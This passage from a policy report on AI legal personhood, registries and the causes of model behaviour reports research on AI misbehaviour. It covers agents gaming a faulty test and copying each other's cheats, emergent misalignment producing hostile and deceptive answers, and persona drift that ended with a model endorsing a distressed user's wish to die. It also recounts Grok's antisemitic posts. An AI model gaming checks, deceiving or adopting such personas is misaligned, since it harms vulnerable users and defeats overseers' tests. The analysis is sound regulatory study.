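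They expect the answer to change if some future systems come to resemble people closely. Someone may want to marry a robot, leave it money or free it from its owner, and those wishes make no legal sense if the robot is an object. They argue that a corporate form would not help much, for three reasons. The new entity would be separate from the robot, which would remain property. The state could revoke the entity's rights, while a right such as freedom from slavery only makes sense if nobody can revoke it. And companies lack some of the rights at issue, such as liberty. They tentatively conclude that legal identity may suit a small class of advanced systems.

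The first objection applies only partly to an A-corp. Its AI manager would have no legal right to run it, but whoever held the private key could still do so. The other two objections matter little for an entity meant to pay for damage. The two proposals serve different purposes, so a government could adopt A-corps for business without deciding whether any machine deserved liberty.

Of these proposals, legal identity depends most on deciding what the person is. A registrar can declare a company's boundaries when creating it, but has to find the boundaries of a being that already exists. Alexander and colleagues admit that this is difficult for systems spread over many servers, where an update could mean that the same individual has learned something or that a new one has replaced it. They propose a certificate of existence in place of a birth certificate, and point out that the drafters of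 the 1951 Refugee Convention agreed on a workable definition of a refugee despite deep disagreement. That precedent gives some reason to think that people could agree on criteria, but an official who interviews an asylum seeker already knows which individual is applying. If a robot's memories were restored from a backup into two new bodies, the official would first have to decide who the applicant was.

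| Proposal | What would be the legal person | If someone copies the model |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, 2017 | A sophisticated autonomous robot | Presumably a second robot would be a second person |
| Arbel and colleagues | The registered A-corp | The copy has no legal standing without a credential |
| Leibo and colleagues | A persistent agent with a stable address | Only one copy can keep the address |
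| Alexander and colleagues, for some future systems | The AI system itself | Unclear which copy keeps the certificate |

As a compromise, some scholars would give an AI system a limited legal status, with assets and insurance but no constitutional rights. Alexander and colleagues think such hybrids fail, because a status that the law invents needs existing persons to act for it, while a being that is a person in its own right is one whether or not anyone declares it so. Leibo and colleagues would reply that all personhood depends on what a community decides to recognise. This dispute may never matter to a court that only wants to compensate a victim, but it would matter a great deal if the state wanted to delete a system that had a certificate.

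### The case against any AI person

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, argued in 2018 that the law should forbid algorithms from running businesses. Arbel and colleagues report the argument that such businesses would be useful mostly for crime and could move to whichever place regulated them least. They reply that anonymous AI activity will happen anyway, and that A-corps would make more of it visible. A country could refuse market access or computing power to agents from places with lax rules.

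An A-corp would be only as traceable as the person named as its owner in the registry, and criminals already pay people to lend their names to companies. The United States has been asking for less information about ownership. Arbel and colleagues note that companies created there are currently exempt from reporting their true owners to the federal government. LoPucki's fear seems justified for any version of the A-corp that lacks strict checks on ownership.

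Ehrett opposes these proposals altogether, arguing that AI is a tool, however sophisticated, and that the companies that design and supply it should be liable for the harm it causes under ordinary product liability law. On this view, making AI a legal person would let those companies shift blame onto it. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight over who should regulate* reports the same concern among lawmakers and legal experts. Ehrett also asks whether the legal person would be the underlying model or the chatbot interface, and how anyone could punish it. A court might order the model withdrawn, as a kind of death penalty, or retrained, but the developer would have to carry out either order.

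Personhood could even increase the developer's power. An AI person would depend on its developer's machines to run, so the developer would become its guardian and speak for its interests in politics. Ehrett also worries that tying personhood to intelligence would lower the standing of people with intellectual disabilities.

The point about blame is convincing when a model becomes a legal person with no money of its own. It applies less to an A-corp, which has assets and a named owner, but it still applies because limited liability exists to protect owners, and Omar would choose how much to put at risk. Combining A-corps with a law like California's, which stops developers and users from blaming an AI's autonomy, would reduce that protection. The injured person could then sue both the A-corp and the company that built the model, if that company had been careless.

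### State laws against AI personhood

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists bans on AI personhood in the American states of Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The first three date from 2022, 2023 and 2024. Tennessee's SB 837 passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2 in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The governor signed it later that month, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026).

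More states may pass such laws. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March. By June, at least nine state legislatures had introduced or enacted similar laws, with bills pending in Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

These laws describe AI very broadly. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines it as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", and Ehrett, who supports the bill's aims, complains that this could include a calculator. The bill summary in the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* excludes "any artificial intelligence (AI) system" from the definition of a person. Neither separates models from instances or personas. A ban doesn't have to, because it can deny personhood to every AI, but a law granting personhood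 would have to specify what counts as one AI.

It is harder to tell whether the bans would stop an A-corp, which is a registered entity with a human owner. Tennessee's law excludes AI from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", and a company is none of these. Alexander and colleagues note that Utah's law uses "legal person" in a sense that includes companies. A court would still have to decide whether a company counts as an AI because AI systems run it. Ohio's bill is much clearer. According to Ehrett's summary, it would prohibit AI systems from owning or controlling property and from serving as officers, directors or managers of a company, so Omar's AI manager could not lawfully do its job there.

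The Regulatory Review calls such laws premature and says that they close the question permanently, even though Anthropic describes the moral status of its own model as "deeply uncertain". "Permanently" is too strong, since a later legislature can repeal a statute. The objection is stronger against the declarations in the Ohio and Missouri bills that AI systems are not sentient, because a legislature can't settle by vote whether a machine has experiences, as it can settle who may own property. Ehrett dislikes these declarations for the opposite reason, arguing that nobody needs a law to say that hammers aren't persons, so a law about AI suggests that there is something to deny.

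The Ohio bill would also generally hold an AI system's "owner or user" responsible for harm, along with the developer or manufacturer where product liability law applied. A company that owned the responsible firm would be liable only if it had intentionally done wrong. Some companies could therefore use subsidiaries to avoid responsibility, although the bill is meant to stop them from using AI to do so. In the Mira case, the owner could be Company A or Company B, and the user, in the everyday sense, is the person in hospital.

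## Whether behaviour depends on the weights, the prompt or the persona

A regulator could order Company B to rewrite Mira's system prompt. If Mira's habit of agreeing with users came from the fine-tuning, the next user may get the same advice about heart medicine even after Company B complies.

Researchers can test which layer of a system a behaviour depends on by changing one layer and keeping the rest the same. They have done this with weights, personas, prompts and the other agents a model works with. In each case, some change made a fairly well-behaved system behave badly, so no single layer is the right target for every rule.

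### Training that spreads to other subjects

The best-known evidence about weights is an effect called emergent misalignment. Beckmann and Butlin recount that the researcher Jan Betley was fine-tuning a model on insecure code for another experiment when he happened to ask it about its own alignment, meaning whether its aims fit human values. The model replied that it was misaligned. Betley and colleagues then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. When asked about matters unrelated to programming, the new model expressed hostility to humans, recommended violence and gave deceptive advice, while a version trained on secure code did not.

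Emergent misalignment also occurs with other kinds of training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports tests of three models, each fine-tuned on a narrow set of medical, financial or sports examples. Each model answered 168 questions outside its subject, repeating each question eight times, which gave 1,344 answers per model. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the financial one and 27.3% for the sports one. Most answers were acceptable, so an inspector who asked each model one question could easily have missed the problem.

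The damage also varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) were able to use a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to predict how badly it would do on particular questions afterwards. The original weights therefore seem to affect where the bad behaviour appears. If Company B's training made Mira careless, Company A's earlier training may be part of the reason the carelessness showed up in medical advice.

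Training on six thousand short examples uses far too little compute to meet any of the compute tests for modified models, and checking the training data may not reveal the problem either. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that the broad misalignment did not appear when researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the users' requests to ask for it. An inspector who read only the code would have found the two sets of training data identical.

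### Character traits inside the model

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, explain both results by treating the assistant as a character. A language model first learns to continue every kind of text, so it must represent many kinds of people. Later training selects and refines one character, the helpful Assistant. Each further training example is then evidence about what that character is like. Somebody who hides security holes in a stranger's code is probably malicious or careless, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious or careless in general. Writing insecure code on request is only following instructions, so it isn't evidence of malice or carelessness.

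Other researchers have found traces of such traits inside models. While a model runs, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted models to display a trait, such as flattery, and then to suppress it, and recorded the activations each time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, explains that the *persona vector* for the trait is the difference between the two averages:

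**v** = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

Adding a multiple of **v** to the activations while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Chen and colleagues concentrated on evil, flattery and making things up, but also found vectors for four other traits. They used two small open models, with about 7 and 8 billion weights.

Marks and colleagues point out that training data, system prompts and examples in the conversation can all move a model along the same persona vector. If Company B measured Mira's activations and found a strong tendency to flatter, it would not know whether the tendency came from its own fine-tuning, the prompt or the user's last ten messages. Persona vectors could help to monitor a companion app, but a court could not tell from them whom to blame.

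Some evidence from GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, suggests that persona vectors are not peculiar to small models. Wang and colleagues (2025) examined versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment and found a "toxic persona" feature, which also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the feature produced more misaligned behaviour, and weakening it produced less.

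A trained preference can affect text outside the Assistant's own replies. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's unfinished message instead of replying as the Assistant. In the message, the user tosses a coin to decide what to ask the Assistant. Heads means an easy probability question, and tails means a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 such messages, the version without the later training usually gave both results about equal probability. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the Assistant's character explains an AI system's behaviour. A rule that assumed a persona contained all of a model's preferences would go beyond the evidence.

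### How a persona drifts

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how many ways personas differ inside a model. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and asked 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role from each of three open models. They kept the answers in which a model had taken on the role, averaged the activations for each role, and looked for the directions along which these averages varied most.

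Four directions explained 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, while Qwen 3 32B needed eight and Llama 3.3 70B needed 19. The main direction was very similar in all three models. It ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles close to the default Assistant, such as reviewer and consultant. Lu and colleagues used this pattern to define an "Assistant Axis", which measures how far a model has moved from its default character. But all the persona directions together explained only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Much of the rest probably reflects topic and sentence structure.

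An assigned persona can greatly change a model's behaviour. Lu and colleagues tested models on 1,100 pairs of a harmful question and a prompt that assigned a character likely to answer it. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received the questions without the character. Each model's weights were the same with and without the character, so a safety test of the weights with an ordinary prompt would have missed most of the harmful behaviour.

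The name of the character a model is playing is a poor guide to how much the role has changed the model. Beckmann and Butlin cite research in which an assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refused harmful requests, while a model that researchers had pushed more deeply into the same character did not.

A persona can also change when nobody is trying to change it. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed close to the default Assistant persona during coding and writing tasks, but drifted from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. In a separate case study, Llama was cautious at first with a simulated user in distress, later claimed a special bond with the user, and finally endorsed the user's wish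 to leave the world behind.

This drift is a problem for companion apps because their users talk about the subjects that caused it in the models. A regulator that approved Mira's description would be approving only Mira's starting point, because Mira's character after 15 messages would also depend on the weights and on what the user had said.

Lu and colleagues tried a remedy called activation capping, which stops a model from moving too far from the Assistant. If **h** is the model's activations, **v** the direction towards the Assistant (with length one) and τ the lowest permitted position along it, the rule is:

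**h** ← **h** − **v** · min(**h**·**v** − τ, 0)

For example, if τ is 10 and the model's position is 7, the bracket gives −3, so the rule adds three units of **v** and moves the model back to 10. If the position is 12, nothing changes. The best settings cut harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on capability tests.

Capping changes neither the weights nor the prompt. It is part of the deployment, so Company B could stop using it without triggering a rule about weights files. Capping also requires access to the activations, which a company using a model through an ordinary API does not have.

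None of the three models is among the most advanced, none used step-by-step reasoning in the experiments, and the users in the long conversations were simulated. These results are a good reason to require tests of long conversations with vulnerable users before a companion app is released, but they are too narrow to justify a statutory limit on persona drift.

### Sixteen hours of Grok

A system prompt can cause trouble on a very large scale. Late on 7 July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI updated the software around Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that users had not prompted some of this. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

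xAI said the update had brought back a set of old instructions. To find the cause, its staff ran experiments on the instructions and identified three passages. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. In a thread full of extremist posts, Grok therefore produced more of the same. xAI concluded that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that Wccftech's *Grok meltdown* reproduces.

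This is xAI's own account, and a company would usually rather admit to a bad prompt than a bad model. The conclusion also goes further than the experiments, which may show only that Grok would not have behaved this way without those three passages. None of them mentions Hitler, and another model might have refused to copy the tone of a Nazi post, so the weights probably contributed as well.

xAI described a different problem that month as a fault in the model. Grok 4 often looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on sensitive subjects, although nothing in its official instructions told it to. xAI added a comment about subjective questions to the system prompt and said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). A prompt can suppress a tendency in the weights, but the tendency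 may return when someone runs the same weights with another prompt. A regulator who accepted a new prompt as the full remedy would have to make sure that nobody else was using the file without it.

### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Behaviour can change even when a company leaves the model and its main instructions alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could still cheat, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the incorrect answer needed to pass it.

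Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. The cheating rate was 94% among agents that saw an accepted cheat and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

The wording of the instructions explains part of the change. The team instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents with an empty record didn't get the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. Seeing a cheat also had a large effect of its own. In an experiment with planted records, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

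Rejecting a cheat did not always stop agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

The choice of model still mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this result doesn't show that a regulator can simply list the safe models.

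Vaid also tested whether the habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The habit seems to have stayed mostly within the instance. Although ending an instance is a poor punishment, here it would have removed most of the problem, as long as someone also cleaned the shared record.

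Testing each agent alone would have missed almost all of this. Whoever runs the team controls the shared record and the automatic check, so a rule about the deployment could require tests of the whole team and hidden checks before the system accepts any work. These were programming tasks with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Nobody yet knows how often a first cheat appears in ordinary business use.

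### When two layers cause harm together

Investigators could study Mira in a similar way. Suppose they have the conversation that put the user in hospital, and they rerun it 1,000 times with each combination of model and prompt. These invented results show how often Mira tells the user to stop taking the medicine:

| | Neutral prompt | Prompt to agree with users |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's original model | 1 | 4 |
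| Company B's fine-tuned variant | 6 | 90 |

With the agreeable prompt, going back to Company A's model would prevent 86 of the 90 bad answers, or about 96%. Keeping the variant and changing the prompt would prevent 84, or about 93%. These shares add up to far more than 100% because the harm requires both the fine-tuning and the prompt, so we can't use the experiment to divide the blame between them.

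A rule about either the weights or the prompt would work in this case, so a legislature could choose on practical grounds. Company B could change the prompt in an afternoon without affecting any other product. Retraining the variant would take longer but would also protect anyone who used it with a different prompt. If the bad answers appeared under every prompt, only a change to the weights or a filter on the answers would help. If different models gave the bad answers when given Mira's description, the rule should cover the persona.

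Such an experiment is possible only if the companies have kept the exact weights, prompt and conversation. It must also reproduce any filters, memories and other agents involved. For most harms, regulators will have to act on weaker evidence.

### Which unit has stable beliefs and aims

A rule that binds a company can work whether or not an AI has goals of its own, but thick identity works only if some unit has goals that last long enough for a penalty to affect them. Philosophers disagree about which unit, if any, has such goals.

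David Chalmers looks for something that lasts through a conversation and has, or at least appears to have, coherent beliefs and desires. In Beckmann and Butlin's account, he rejects the model because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently across conversations. He prefers the thread, which continues even if the service changes models halfway through.

Jonathan Birch thinks that no candidate lasts as a continuing mind. A model produces each token in a separate run, and he argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one run to the next. He considers this connection too weak to make the runs parts of one mind, and calls the character that seems to persist an illusion.

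Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more passes between the runs. When a model processes a token, each of its attention heads (the parts that draw information from earlier text) computes two lists of numbers: a key, which indicates what kind of information is available at that point, and a value, which contains the information. The KV cache stores both. At a later token, each head computes a query, compares it with the stored keys and mixes in the values whose keys match best. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 8 stored values in each of 80 layers for each of the 100 earlier tokens. That makes 64,000 links, each carrying 128 numbers.

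Some of this information seems to work like a plan. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before the word appeared anywhere in the transcript, and it influenced the words that followed.

Suppose the service changes models after "His hunger". The new model can't use the old cache, because a cache works only with the weights that produced it. It has to process the transcript again to build its own cache, and might finish the line with "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation has contained two minds, one for each model, whereas Chalmers would say that one thread continued.

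If the conversation moves to another server running the same model, the cache rebuilt there is almost identical, including the plan to end with "rabbit". This helps Beckmann and Butlin explain how an instance can survive a move, but Birch could reply that if the transcript and the weights are enough to rebuild everything in the cache, perhaps they were the only lasting connection. Beckmann and Butlin can answer that the plan did guide the words as the model produced them. Their argument shows that an instance has a rich internal history, but it doesn't show that this history amounts to a mind.

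Beckmann and Butlin also propose two units based on personas. An *instance-persona* is the part of an instance in which one persona is active. If minds are instance-personas, a new mind begins when Mira turns from a cheerful friend into a mystic who claims to be conscious. A *model-persona* is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a given persona, wherever it appears. On this view, a user who lost an account and later got the same model to produce the same character would have found the same mind again.

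In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin let Qwen 3 32B drift into a character that claimed to be conscious. They then altered the stored activations from its earlier replies by about 15% along the Assistant Axis, but left the transcript unchanged. Before the change, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten of its answers to "who are you?" Afterwards, it called itself a language model in all ten. The persona evidently depended partly on what the instance had stored. Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that the test is preliminary and covers only one open model.

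Each view gives a different count in the Mira case. Suppose 500 of Mira's 10,000 conversations switch once to a second model. Another 200 stay on the first model, but in each of them Mira drifts into the same mystical persona and stays in it.

| Unit | Number in this example |
|---|---|
| Thread (Chalmers) | 10,000 |
| Instance (Beckmann and Butlin) | 10,500 |
| Instance-persona | 10,700 |
| Model-persona | 3: friendly Mira on each model, and the mystic on the first |
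| No lasting unit (Birch) | None |

None of the candidate units yet looks stable enough to be fined. The model-persona depends most on personas having clear boundaries, and the evidence for those boundaries is still partial, though a legislature might favour this unit because there are only three to deal with. A model-persona's conversations also share no memories, so information about a penalty in one would not reach the others. An instance remembers what happened to it, but its aims may change with its persona, and it may end before any court has heard the case.

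### What a model takes itself to be

The boundaries may also depend on what people tell the model. According to Yoshizawa and Kanai's *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), Douglas and colleagues found that different ways of framing the boundary of an AI's identity can influence how models behave and describe themselves. For example, Mira might act differently if Company B told it that it is this one conversation rather than the character in all 10,000.

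Yoshizawa and Kanai distinguish a persona, which many agents can share, from a continuing self with its own remembered past. A new model that takes over Mira's saved chats may use those memories differently. It might still have access to the information about the heart condition but no longer respond more carefully because of it.

A court therefore shouldn't decide what counts as one AI by asking the AI. Its answer might reflect a sentence that Company B put in the prompt and could change before the next case.

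## What model and agent registries list

A government can decide what counts as one AI by keeping a register and choosing what each entry stands for. A car register lists vehicles, and a company register lists firms. An entry in an AI register could stand for a developer, a model, a product or a single agent. Existing registers differ on this, partly because registers can serve different purposes.

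One purpose of a registry is to let a government know what exists. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) traces this purpose back to the Qin dynasty, which began imposing legal surnames on the Chinese population in the 4th century BC. Fixed names and maps of landholdings helped early states work out who owed tax. A government that wants to know which powerful AI systems exist mainly needs the registry to list models.

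Courts need a defendant's name and an address for the legal papers. Anyone suing a company can look these up without first finding its shareholders. A registry entry for a model is little use in a lawsuit unless it leads to a person or company that can answer the claim.

A register can also control who may do business. A doctor who loses registration, for example, has to stop practising. This is a reason for making entries narrow enough to suspend separately. If the only entry is for Company A's model, suspending that entry because of Mira would also stop the translation tool.

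### New York registers companies

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the statement to list the company's trading names, addresses, main owners and three people officials can contact. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more, while a publicly traded one need list only owners of 50% or more.

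The section doesn't require the company to name any model. Yet the company has to renew the statement whenever ownership of "the frontier model" changes, as well as every two years and after any material change to the information. In another drafting slip, the Act describes penalties for anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term it doesn't define. The state office in charge can ask for more information, so it could probably require a list of models without new legislation.

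For now, the public will learn about models from the developers' own websites. New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which rewrote the RAISE Act this year, requires a frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. The report includes details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. Two companies could therefore make the same change to their models, and only one might have to report it.

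A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company required to register. Companies have a stronger reason to comply because the attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a required document.

The register is new. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment in September. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the office opened its online portal on 10 November, that the portal is behind a login, and that the state had not named any registrants. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a week later the attorney general announced a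 unit to enforce the Act. The office will eventually have to publish a list of the companies that have filed.

### The EU's database and its separate notification

The EU's database of high-risk systems has an entry for each product, whatever model it runs on. Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, the provider registers the system, and a public body that uses it registers that use. Most of the information must be public and machine-readable. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 required providers to list the system's trade name, its intended purpose, the countries where it was available and whether it was still on sale, and to keep the entry up to date. The entry had no separate field for the underlying model.

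This year's amending law shortened the required contents. The Commission had also wanted to remove the entries for systems that are used in a high-risk field but that their providers judge not to be high-risk. One example might be a tool that only corrects the spelling in a triage nurse's notes. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that legislators kept these entries but simplified them. That was a good decision, because without the entries a regulator could not easily find companies that had wrongly exempted themselves.

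Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49* describes the main exception to public access. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a separate section that has fewer details and that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read.

The EU database does not exist yet. Henning (2026) reported in July, in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, that the Commission would set it up only in the second half of 2027. The amending law postponed most high-risk duties but not the separate article on registration, so companies may have had a duty to register since 2 August 2026.

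The European Commission has put a trial version of its *High-Risk AI Systems Database* online. It promises "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU", which is an exaggeration because the database would not include the ordinary Mira app, and private companies don't have to record their use of high-risk systems.

The largest models fall under a different procedure, in Article 52 of the AI Act. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission must publish a list of the models that do pose systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Each entry covers one model. An update by the original developer doesn't create a second entry,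 because the Commission treats that developer's later training as part of the same model.

### China's filing numbers

China's system connects a product to the model it runs on. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The regulator publishes a list of the services that have passed, giving the company's name and a filing number for each.

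Hadfield mentions a 2024 draft standard under which a model had to answer a set percentage of questions from a standard question bank "correctly" to pass. The register is therefore close to a licence, whereas New York and the EU notification procedure mainly collect information.

A company whose product only calls a model already on the list follows a simpler process. It registers the product with the local branch of the internet regulator, and the app must show users the model's name and filing number. By the end of 2024, the national regulator had listed 302 services, and local branches had registered 105 products this way. An app like Mira also needs the separate safety assessment that China's companion rules have required since July 2026.

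| Register | What one entry stands for | Who files | Main contents | When it must change | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | A company | Large frontier developer | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | Every two years, after a material change, or when a model is sold | A list of companies, without the contacts |
| EU high-risk database | A product with a listed purpose | Provider; public bodies for their own use | Trade name, purpose, status | When the details change | Most entries, but not those for policing and borders |
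| EU notification | A general-purpose model | Developer | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | When another model meets the threshold | A list of models |
| China, full filing | A generative AI service and its model | Service provider | Security assessment and model details | After significant changes | Service, company and number |
| China, lighter route | A product that calls a filed model | Company offering the product | The product and the filed model | When the product or its model changes | The model's name and number, shown in the app |

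### Registering models and agents separately

Hadfield proposes two registers because she thinks governments and courts have different problems. Governments can't see what the most advanced models are or do, because developers keep that knowledge to themselves. Courts will have trouble finding anyone to hold to a contract that an AI agent made.

She proposed her plan for models in July 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. It would require developers to register their most advanced models before deploying them in the country. They proposed a threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model, and expected to move it over time. The threshold would mark the limit of the government's knowledge, and they did not claim that models became dangerous at that point.

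Each entry would give the amount of computing and data used in training, the number of weights, the sources of the data, the tests the developer had run, and what the developer knew about the model's abilities and risks. The developer would not have to pass any test, but would face penalties for incomplete or fraudulent answers. Only the government would see the entries.

A year later, McKernon and co-authors developed the case in *AI Model Registries* (2024). They wanted a register that would let governments monitor the leading models, classify them, and write rules for particular abilities. They hoped it would also create common standards and train officials. They found that some countries had taken early steps, but that registration of frontier models still fell well short of practice in other industries.

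Andrew Ng compares a model to an electric motor, while Hadfield compares it to electricity, which governments regulate both directly and through the appliances that use it. Her comparison fits a model that one company serves to thousands of others, because a fault at the source affects all of them. It fits a downloaded model less well, because the developer can no longer cut off access to it.

The most unusual part of her plan puts a duty on customers. A business that buys access to a model would have to check that the model is registered, just as an employer must check that a new worker is allowed to work. Developers, including foreign ones the government could not easily fine, would then need to register to sell access. If one company disclosed a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, the government could suspend a model's registration, and legitimate customers would have to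 stop using it.

Hadfield wants a public register of agents. She borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which someone gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website. The agent might spend months hiring people, signing contracts with suppliers and setting prices. A supplier who doesn't get paid needs to know whom to sue. If the law makes the user or the developer liable, the register must link the agent to that person or company. If the law lets the agent be sued directly, the register must also record its assets, as the A-corp registry would.

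Private companies could run such registers, and some are exploring the idea. Hadfield replies that a private scheme binds only its members. If a delivery agent's robot knocks over a cyclist who is not a member, the cyclist needs a public record to consult.

### Looking up Mira

Suppose Company A earns $10 billion a year, Company B is small, and both offer their products in all three places. Someone looking up what is behind Mira would find very different information in each register.

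| Register | Company A's model | Company B's variant | Mira | The conversation that went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Not named; Company A is on the list | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| EU high-risk database | No field for it | No field for it | Only if it has a listed purpose, such as ranking emergency patients | No entry |
| EU notification | Entry | No entry, because the extra training was too small | No entry | No entry |
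| China | Entry, if Company A has filed it | Perhaps, if Company B has to file it | The app, with the filed model's number | No entry |
| Hadfield's model register | Entry, visible only to the government | Depends on how the law treats variants | No entry | No entry |
| Hadfield's agent register | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Only if Mira acts as an agent | Depends on what counts as one agent |

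Company B is missing from New York's register by design. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only hosts or builds on other companies' models is not a frontier developer. Company B did some training of its own, but far too little to qualify. The name Mira would appear only if a large developer did business under it.

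The Chinese app is the most informative for an ordinary user, who could trace the character's name to the filed model without asking Company B. The lighter route suits a product that calls a filed model unchanged, so Company B might need a full filing for its fine-tuned version. The number on the screen would then refer to that version.

No existing register has an entry for the conversation. The instance identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed could add one to a company's own records. If the user in hospital wanted to sue, the company register would help more than any of the AI registers in New York or Brussels, because it gives Company B's address.

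### Models that change every week

If Company A updates its model every Monday, a registry entry written in January describes a model used for only one week of the year. Filing a full entry every week would burden the company, and officials would soon stop reading the filings.

A register could instead give each model a permanent number and each version a short entry. Company A would file the full set of tests once, then add a dated line for each update and file new tests only after large changes. An official could suspend version 31 and let customers go back to version 30. This would do much less damage than withdrawing the whole model.

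The register could link each version to an exact file by storing a *hash*, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. Changing one weight produces a completely different hash, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. A different hash doesn't show whether the change was trivial or dangerous. A model released in two number formats, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would need two hashes. A customer who uses a model through an API has no file to check and must trust the provider or an auditor who has inspected the provider's servers.

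A register of weights would also not show changes to other parts of a product. For example, xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on a change of instructions, which would not have altered any hash of the weights. The entry for a deployment could include a hash of the system prompt, which would let an investigator confirm which prompt was in use without making the prompt public.

### Copies that nobody registered

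When Company A publishes its weights, the register still has one entry, although a million people may have the file. Hadfield's customer check works when somebody sells access to the model, but not when a person runs a free copy at home. She leaves open whether a business that downloads a model for internal use should have to check it too.

Hadfield could set this problem aside in her article because open-weight models were then much smaller than GPT-4 and fell below the proposed threshold. That is no longer a safe assumption because DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights.

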